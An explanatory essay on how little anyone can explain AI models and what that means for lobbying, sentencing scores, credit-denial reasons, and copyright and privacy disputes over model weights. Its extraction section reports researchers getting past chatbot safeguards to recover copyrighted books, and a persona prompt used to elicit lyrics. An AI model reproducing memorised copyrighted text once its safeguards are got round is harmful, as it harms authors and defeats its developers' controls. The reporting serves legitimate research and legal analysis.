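Although a16z's argument is unsound, it contains a fairly strong case for openness as an aid to safety research. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that auditors who can see a model's weights and activations can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what emerges. Anyone can do these things with an open model, while the auditor of a closed one needs the developer's permission. This supports letting outsiders examine models, but gives no reason to think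 they already understand them.

The Lords committee took the competition argument seriously without relying on the black-box claim. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee wanted the government to make market competition an explicit policy aim, take a nuanced approach to open and closed models, and quickly review the security implications. In the Senate, Schumer (2023) concluded in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that competition in the open-source community could help improve safety controls, but only if the leading developers changed how they built their models, starting with a more modular approach.

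### The claim that nobody understands these models

If Anyone Builds It answers "No" to the question of whether experts understand what goes on inside AI models. It compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in it. If Anyone Builds It estimates that interpretability has not reached a thousandth of that standard, but acknowledges that this figure was not calculated.

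They also reply to the objection that engineers already know the mathematics of these models. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds needs an explanation of the gears, not a lecture on quantum fields. They argue that knowing how a chip multiplies numbers, or how training adjusts the weights, is also knowledge at the wrong level. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that access to the weights settles the matter. It is weaker against research on features and circuits, which tries to explain models at the level the gears explain a differential.

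In 2024 many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, studied the mistake in a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The model's most active internal parts included some associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. An outside lab could do this because Meta had published the weights, which is the kind of benefit that Andreessen Horowitz had promised. But correcting this one error took new research, while a programmer could have fixed the same error in a five-line program within minutes.

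People often cite developers' statements in support of stronger claims than the developers made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accepts that this is true of the connections between neurons, but objects that the industry habitually says the same about parts of the technology it does understand. The objection matters in law because a developer who can't explain a neuron can still say what data it chose, what tests it ran and what it told customers.

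The article goes too far when it calls a model "an impenetrable cluster of numerical values" and says this makes models uneditable. Transluce had already understood a model's internals well enough to change its answer. Nanda, who had dismissed the a16z claim, also rejects the opposite extreme. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that neural networks are "only kind of a black box" and compared interpretability to biology, where researchers have learned a great deal about organisms without finding laws as tidy as those of physics. A legislator could most safely rely on Nanda's description. Amodei's is accurate if "understand" means having a complete account, but it could mislead a listener into thinking that developers know nothing.

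People who stress how little anyone understands AI sometimes want to slow it down. In *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI and what DC could do* (July 2023), Klein, a journalist, suggested that politicians could win a fight for a level of interpretability that "basically renders the major systems null and void right now". He thought that openly trying to slow companies down was bad politics, but that requiring them to meet a condition before releasing a product made sense to voters.

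Such a condition would have amounted to a ban until researchers could meet it, and nobody knew how long that would take. This helps explain why investors might want lawmakers to believe that the problem was solved. Klein's proposal relies on an accurate view of the science, but the ban would be justified only if the models were dangerous enough, and opacity alone does not show that they are.

### SB 1047 and the demand for proof

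In 2024 a16z opposed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on catastrophic risks from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California State Assembly, the bill's main duties would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. None of these duties would have required a developer to explain a model's internals.

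Opponents described a much harsher bill. According to a16z, developers would have "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the dangerous purposes the bill defined. If the bill had required this, the objection would have been decisive, because nobody had a way to supply such proof in 2024 or has one now.

As Lovely points out, however, the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later replaced this with reasonable care, an even lower standard. A developer can take reasonable care with a model it does not fully understand by testing it, limiting its use and watching what happens.

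The firm's position in 2024 is hard to reconcile with what it had told Biden. If recent advances had made the logic of AI models transparent, developers should have been much better able to show what their models could do. The bill was also concerned with misuse, which could explain the difference. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so a full understanding of the original would not tell its developer everything that altered copies might do. But that explanation also weakens the 2023 claim, because it means that understanding a model would not have ensured its integrity after release.

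The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter whose signatories said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Such a rule would be alarming for an opaque technology, since even careful developers are sometimes surprised by what their models can do. Wiener called the signatories' claim "categorically false". The bill's criminal liability applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government, and a developer doesn't need to understand a model's weights to avoid lying about the model. Wiener answered both firms in a July 2024 open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

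Most of the opposition rested on economic objections, which don't depend on how well anyone understands a model. In August 2024 a16z told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, and mentioned that it had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. House Science Committee Democrats warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. After legislators amended the bill that month, the committee's Democrats welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

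Either side could use opacity more convincingly. A supporter could argue that the law should make developers test a new model and prepare for surprises, because they cannot predict from its design what it will do. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic backed the bill, according to Lovely. An opponent could reply that "reasonable care" means little where there is no agreed way to test. Draief had told the Lords that the industry had no standard methods for evaluating models, and Solaiman had told them that some risks cannot be assessed until people are using the model.

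The opponent's point is serious, and a better argument than the claim that the bill demanded the impossible. But it mainly supports having a regulator or standards body decide which tests are enough, since courts regularly apply the standard of reasonable care to new technologies. A developer that ran the best tests available and acted on the results would have had a good defence even if the tests missed something.

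Governor Gavin Newsom acknowledged the risks but vetoed the bill. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) reported that Casado, one of the bill's most forceful critics, was by that December tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, the 2025 successor bill no longer made companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, but the industry lobbied against it too.

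### The case for open models in 2026

By the summer of 2026 a16z was defending open models without saying that anyone had solved the black-box problem. In July it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter to American policymakers. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and some twenty others also signed, including Mistral and Replit, whose leaders had signed the earlier letter to Biden.

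The signatories argue that open weights let many researchers examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Examining how a model behaves requires only testing, which outsiders can do, so the new argument doesn't depend on the premise that was false in 2023. Most of it is accurate.

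The signatories also admit that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Casado's statement left this out. It makes their comparison with open-source software less reassuring than they suggest. A volunteer who finds a flaw in an open model can publish a better version, but nobody can make people stop using the old one, as with the facial recognition software that Koshiyama described. Whether governments should restrict open models depends largely on how much harm the old copies could do and how much defenders would benefit from having the same models.

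## Sentencing and credit scores: secrecy, complexity and the duty to give reasons

The best-known American ruling on an unexplained score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered his scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The program's developer could have explained how it worked. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included three COMPAS scores, all of which marked him as high risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed two consecutive sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

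### What Loomis could check

Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not tell whether the scores were accurate without knowing how COMPAS weighed its inputs. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the weighting as a trade secret. Loomis also objected that the program judged him by group data and took account of gender. The parties disagreed about how it used gender, which Northpointe could easily have explained. Loomis said it counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender.

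The court answered that Loomis could at least check the inputs. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The judge had seen only the same report. But a program can compute a wrong score from correct answers. If COMPAS gave parole violations ten times the proper weight, Loomis could have confirmed all 21 answers without discovering the error.

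The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any report containing the scores must also warn the judge, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about race, and that nobody has yet validated the program on a Wisconsin population. The warnings give judges no guidance on how far to discount a high score.

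Loomis lost largely because the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The case is therefore weak authority for basing a decision on a score that nobody in court can explain. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that a court may consider COMPAS but that relying on it would violate due process. The distinction is hard to enforce because the main evidence of how much a score mattered is the judge's own account.

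Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on its history and accuracy, but the court refused without comment. Abrahamson wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get." The court could have asked Northpointe how the program weighed its inputs, though the brief might not have revealed this.

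Nothing in the opinion suggests that Northpointe did not understand its own program. The court could have removed most of the obstacle by ordering the company to disclose its method, perhaps to an expert bound to secrecy.

### Four variables did as well

Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, which found that a model with four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds generally, secrecy did not make the predictions more accurate, and the state could have used a model that a defendant can read.

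Abrahamson also cited studies in the program's favour, including one from New York State that put its accuracy at 71%. These studies don't refute Zhang and colleagues, because a program can be satisfactory and still do no better than four variables. A better reply is that COMPAS also assesses an offender's needs, such as help with housing or substance abuse, which the four variables would not show, but Loomis had challenged only the risk scores.

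Outsiders could test these scores without knowing the formula. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study for the department found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed this. Such tests can show how often a program errs and whom the errors hurt, but they cannot show whether COMPAS was wrong about Loomis.

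### The American duty to explain a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse credit, a duty Northpointe did not have. Congress reasoned that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes or improve their credit.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give their principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates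 to repaying a loan.

The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether that was too short. The Act therefore requires the lender to disclose only which inputs mattered most to a particular decision, not how the model works internally.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses, even if its model is too complex for it to identify the reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense", according to the document. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

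The agency withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, and the CFPB's running list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows no replacement. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the withdrawal notice covered 67 documents and did not question the content of any of them. The agency had adopted a general policy of not issuing guidance, and it said it would review whether to reinstate some of the documents.

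The Act and the regulation still require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complex models. A lender that pleaded complexity today would no longer have the 2022 guidance against it, but it would need a court to create that exception. A court would be unlikely to do so for a lender that chose the model itself.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of them alters the notice of reasons.

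One change removed the effects test, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group more than others. A refused applicant can still use the notice to find an error, but the notice is now less useful as a first step towards a discrimination claim under the regulation.

The duty to give reasons also applies only to credit decisions. As the National Consumer Law Center (2026) told Congress, a landlord or bank that turns someone away because of a consumer report must say where the report came from, but not what in the report led to the refusal. If no consumer report was used, even that notice is not required. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had improperly frozen or closed, relying largely on an automated fraud detector.

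Colorado will fill part of this gap on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Loomis had roughly the same access to his data. Such access helps when an input is wrong, but an applicant cannot tell from a long list of inputs which of them mattered.

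### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law developed a stronger duty to give reasons through data protection. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out, so the score alone gave her nothing to dispute. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

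In *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A formula alone is not enough, because most people could not work out from it what had counted against them. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

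The law firm CMS sums up the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" (*CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making*, 2025). Trade secrets are therefore less of an obstacle, since a company can often explain a decision without revealing its whole method. If the company believes that even the explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the customer may see (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025).

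A Wisconsin judge could have used the same procedure in Loomis's case. The procedure works less well against complexity than against secrecy, because the court assumed that the company has an explanation to give. A company without one would seem to be in breach, much as it would be under the American guidance of 2022. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions.

### Working out the reasons

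Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding up points. The average applicant gets 700, the pass mark is 640, and one applicant gets 620. Compared with the average, this applicant loses 45 points for heavy card use, 30 for missed payments and 10 for a short credit history, and gains 5 for income, a net loss of 80 points.

The notice should list card use first and missed payments second, and leave out income, which raised the score. It is less clear whether to include the short credit history, which accounts for only 10 of the 85 lost points. With an average history, the applicant would have scored 630 and still failed. Average card use alone would have brought the score to 665, and an average payment record alone to 650, and either score would have passed. Those two figures could be useful to a European customer.

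The CFPB's commentary lets lenders compare an applicant with either the average applicant or people who only just passed. Suppose those people, too, tend to use their cards heavily and have short credit histories, but have missed few payments.

| Factor | Points against the average applicant | Points against applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card use | −45 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −25 |
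| Length of credit history | −10 | +5 |
| Income | +5 | +5 |
| Total | −80 | −20 |

Missed payments are now the main reason, card use is a minor one, and credit history counts in the applicant's favour. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both columns, and the commentary allows either method.

### Shapley values

The example is easy because the lender adds up separate points. In many models, the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose heavy card use alone would lower a score by 25 points and missed payments alone by 10, but the two together would lower it by 75. There is no obvious way to divide the 75 points between them.

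Shapley values offer one. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. To apply them here, start with the reference applicant and switch the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time. If card use comes first, it costs 25 points and missed payments cost the other 50. If missed payments come first, they cost 10 and card use costs 65. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, which gives 45 for card use and 30 for missed payments. For n inputs, the value of input i is:

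φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The sum runs over every such S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Shapley values always add up to the whole difference between the two scores, which makes them attractive for dividing up blame, but they don't predict how many points an applicant would gain by changing something. In this example, the Shapley values are 45 for card use and 30 for payment record, but bringing card use down to the reference level would recover 65 points, and an average payment record would recover 50. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to know these gains.

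The time needed for exact calculation doubles with each added input. Each input can have either the applicant's value or the reference value, so 20 inputs produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If each combination takes a thousandth of a second, running them all would take about 17 minutes per applicant. With 30 inputs, it would take about 12 days.

Lenders rarely need to run every combination. If the model adds up points, subtraction gives the exact answer. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP finds exact values by following the branches. For any other model, a lender can average over a random sample of input orders. A thousand orders of 20 inputs take about 20,000 runs, or 20 seconds at the same speed, and give an estimate that improves with more orders. The lender can also group related inputs, since five groups have only 32 combinations. A lender therefore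 has a poor argument if it claims that finding reasons for an ordinary credit model takes too much computation.

### Why methods disagree

Methods also differ in how they treat correlated inputs. Replacing one input at a time can create applicants who are unlikely to exist, such as someone with a very low income and an enormous credit limit, and the model's score for such a person may mean little. Some methods avoid this by filling in values that are likely given the applicant's other data, but they can then assign importance to an input the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use. Such an explanation would be a poor basis for an American notice, which may name only factors the lender actually scored.

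Methods may also be designed to answer different questions. One divides the gap between two scores among the factors, while another searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Both results can be correct even when they identify different factors.

Lenders could abuse this by trying several methods and reporting whichever reasons were least embarrassing. Regulators could prevent most of this abuse by making lenders choose a method in advance and keep a record of it. They could also have lenders test the stated reasons by changing the inputs named in them and running the model again, which requires no access to the model's internals. If the score barely changes, either something is wrong with the reasons or another input is masking the effect.

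### Language models

Much of this also applies if a language model makes a similar decision. Suppose a lender gave a model an application containing 20 facts and had it answer "approve" or "refuse". The lender could vary the facts, record the probability of "approve", and estimate Shapley values as before. At an assumed tenth of a cent per run, 20,000 runs would cost $20 per applicant, while testing a few suspected reasons would cost a few cents.

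Listing the inputs is harder. A scorecard uses only the factors its designers gave it, but a language model may also respond to an applicant's spelling, name or tone, and a test that varied only the 20 facts would miss this. Deleting a fact to test its effect can also give a misleading result, because the model may treat the absence as suspicious. The lender can't rely on asking the model for its reasons either, as Haiku 3.5's account of addition showed.

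The methods work poorly for long answers. A person who complains that a chatbot wrote something false about them is disputing a piece of text rather than a score, and there is no natural reference answer to compare the text with. Whether the model holds personal data about that person is a separate legal question.

Looking inside a model still requires choosing a comparison. In activation patching, a common experiment, researchers copy internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt to see which parts of the model restore the original answer. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that the choice of measure can change which parts rank as most important, and that altered prompts can push the model into unusual internal states. Similar choices can lead two lenders to give different reasons for refusing the same applicant.

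A lender can avoid most of these difficulties by using the language model only to extract facts from documents and using a scorecard to make the decision. The lender could then easily state its reasons, although applicants would still need a way to correct facts the model misread.

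## Copyright and privacy disputes over what a model's weights contain

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can be a copy of someone's work, and reached different answers. A Munich court held that two OpenAI models contained copies of nine German song lyrics. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, stored no copies of Getty Images' photographs. Neither court based its ruling on an explanation of how the model worked internally. The Munich court said it did not need one, and research on extracting text from models suggests it was right.

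### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the pop hit "Atemlos". Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on them. According to the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers made sure ChatGPT was not searching the web and asked it simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were and how the chorus went. ChatGPT answered with altered but clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics.

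OpenAI replied that its models store no specific training data. It said that their weights reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset and that the probabilities of particular words arise only when a user types a prompt. It also said that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers by trying prompts repeatedly, and that the answers were inconsistent. GEMA said that the models contained the complete, unaltered lyrics. It argued that a model always gives the same probabilities for the same prompt, and that the mistakes in the answers came from the randomness the chatbot adds when it picks each word.

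GEMA was right that the weights fix the probabilities of a model's output for any given prompt. OpenAI was right that the model produces nothing until someone enters a prompt, but a recording stored as an MP3 file also makes no sound until someone plays it. GEMA's claim that the lyrics were complete and unaltered in the weights went further than its evidence, because a model that had learned them imperfectly would also make mistakes.

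To show that a user can steer a chatbot into producing almost anything, OpenAI gave it 13 small puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", two of the songs in the case. The court thought this helped GEMA, whose lawyers had obtained lyrics by supplying little more than a title. The words must therefore have come from the model, since the lyrics were too long and complex for coincidence. Some of the lawyers' tests used a customised chatbot whose instructions described it as an expert that knew all lyrics, which might make a model more willing to answer but can't supply the words.

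European law gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner or form". To decide whether a work has been reproduced, German courts ask whether a physical object holds it in a form people can perceive, with a device if necessary. LG München I compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original, and held that GEMA did not have to point to a separate record of each song. The court acknowledged that nobody fully understands what each layer of a neural network does, but held that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

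OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court held that the exception covers copies made while preparing the training data, but not copies that remain in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty had dropped its claims about training and about the images users could generate by the time of the judgment. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped the training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. After Stability blocked the prompts in question, Getty dropped the claim about generated images, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

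The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model. Getty argued that the model counted as one because making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. The law firm William Fry points out that Getty did not say the model stored its photographs.

The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" under the Act, but held that an article must contain a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. The judge said that after training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", and called Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

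AI companies will want to quote that sentence elsewhere. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes it as a finding on the evidence, but Getty had not argued the opposite. The finding is therefore weak authority against a claimant who can extract a work from a model. The judge also described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features. That is true of every such model, including those that can reproduce a book, because a pattern can be specific enough to determine a whole text.

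Getty's appeal was pending when Hogan Lovells last listed the case, and OpenAI's was pending in April 2026 (Förster, 2026). Förster cites one German scholar who finds the Munich ruling convincing at its core and another who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. The Court of Justice of the European Union may settle the disagreement, since it interprets the directive that the Munich court applied. A related case, C-250/25, was before it in 2025 (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

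### How an extraction test works

A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. In the standard test, a researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and measures how likely it is to produce exactly the other 50.

Someone with access to the model's probabilities does not have to generate any text for this. They run the passage through the model once, read off the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and multiply:

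p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 190 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000000000000009 | about a quadrillion |

Even a model good enough to guess each token of an unfamiliar novel correctly half the time would almost never get 50 in a row right. A high result therefore nearly always means that the model has memorised the passage.

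Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on 200 books and 14 models. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%. To check for false alarms, they also tested books published after the models were trained. In one novel from 2025, no passage reached a probability of a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

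Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book and George Orwell's *1984*. About 96% of *Harry Potter* lay in passages above the threshold, and 43% in passages the model would reproduce at least half the time. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got the model to write out almost the whole 304-page book with only small differences. But most of the 200 books were hardly memorised, and the researchers could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta, from each model for which they reported figures.

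Cooper and colleagues concluded that both sides in the copyright cases oversimplify. Authors describe models as giant copying machines, while companies say models contain only statistical correlations. In this case, the model memorised about 0.6% of the passages in its training data. A company can truthfully call that a tiny fraction, but it includes an entire bestseller.

The project used the equivalent of 394 days of computing on a single chip to run more than 3,000 experiments. At an assumed $3 an hour, that comes to about $28,000, or less than $10 per experiment. Tracing the circuits behind a single word costs more in labour and usually fails. The extraction test is cheap because it answers a much narrower question. If a model with no internet access continues a long passage word for word, the passage must be in its weights, whether or not anyone can find the neurons involved.

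### Newer tests, and a disputed one

Exact matching misses passages that a model reproduces with a word or two changed, as ChatGPT did with the lyrics. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing one passage exactly, but at least a 36% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two slightly different versions. Estimating these chances reliably by generating text can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper's method instead searches the most likely continuations and gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability, with about as much computation as 20 attempts.

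Outsiders can also test commercial chatbots, although they usually see only the replies. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3. They had to get past safeguards to recover 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments on other books yielded 10% or less. These results show why an output filter is only a partial answer to a claim like GEMA's, since it can stop a chatbot from reciting a text but doesn't remove the text from the weights.

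A poorly designed test can greatly overstate what a model contains. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) retrained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, and reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes that figure, and decided to do so publicly because prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite it.

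The study counted any run of five words that matched the book, while researchers normally require about 37. It also gave the model a detailed summary of each passage, so a capable model could have reconstructed short phrases from the names and events it had just read. OpenAI's 13 puzzles are an extreme case of the same problem. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported that the model had memorised between 20% and 51% of the book, although no output matched the passage it was based on for more than 20 words. Liu and Mireshghallah did not report running the same procedure on books too new to be in the training data, which would have shown how many matches were false alarms.

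Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of more than 460 words, are genuine. The study is therefore good evidence that the models memorised parts of some books, but not that they memorised most of them. A court that admitted the 85–90% figure without asking how long the matches were would be misled.

GEMA's next case raised a similar question about counting attempts. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno and forbade the company to store six works (for one, only the chorus) as parameters of a model in Germany. LG München I (2026) recorded that GEMA's side had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but no melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos" and four times for "Mambo No. 5", and GEMA said it had chosen the most striking result for each song. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA would have chosen the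 one for "Atemlos" from up to 352.

GEMA said the other recordings infringed too. If so, presenting only some of them does little harm. A long enough match in even one recording would be hard to explain as chance, but a short or loose resemblance found once in 352 tries would prove very little. Claimants should have to report how often they tried and succeeded, and developers can help by supplying the probabilities.

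### What a successful extraction leaves open

Extraction can prove that a text is in a model, but a failed attempt does not prove that the text is absent. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A developer that reports a low extraction rate should have to say how long its prompts were.

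The test also does not show where the model got the text. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, and could still extract a few passages of one such book. These were famous quotations, including some from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably learned them from websites. This limitation matters when a claimant alleges that a developer used a pirated copy of a particular book, though it did not matter in the Munich case because nobody disputed the source.

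Most outputs do not repeat any training text. If a model writes a new song that sounds like Grönemeyer, an extraction test cannot show how much "Männer", his other songs or the work of thousands of imitators influenced it. Retraining the model without "Männer" and comparing the results would be the direct way to find out, but doing this for every work would be far too expensive. A scheme that paid authors according to their influence on each output would therefore have to rely on estimates, even if extraction tests improved.

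In two American cases decided in 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judges held that training a model can be fair use. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Later tests suggest that there was little such evidence to find for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

Cooper and colleagues argue that a model may count as a derivative work of a book it has largely memorised, which could expose a developer to damages of up to $150,000 per work or an order to destroy the model. They also think authors will struggle to bring such claims as a class action, because memorisation varies so much from book to book. The developer looks responsible if a simple question produces the text, but a user who needs thousands of attempts looks more like the person doing the copying. The Munich court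 similarly held OpenAI liable for what its chatbot wrote in answer to simple prompts.

### The wrong date of birth

Privacy law raises the same question about individual facts. European law entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to a regulator that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

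According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the complainant's incorrect date of birth, saying this was not possible. OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him. It also failed to disclose what data it held about him or where the data came from.

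A second complaint concerned a worse error: ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked it who he was, that he had murdered two of his sons. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the chatbot correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI later updated its model, but noyb did not consider the matter settled.

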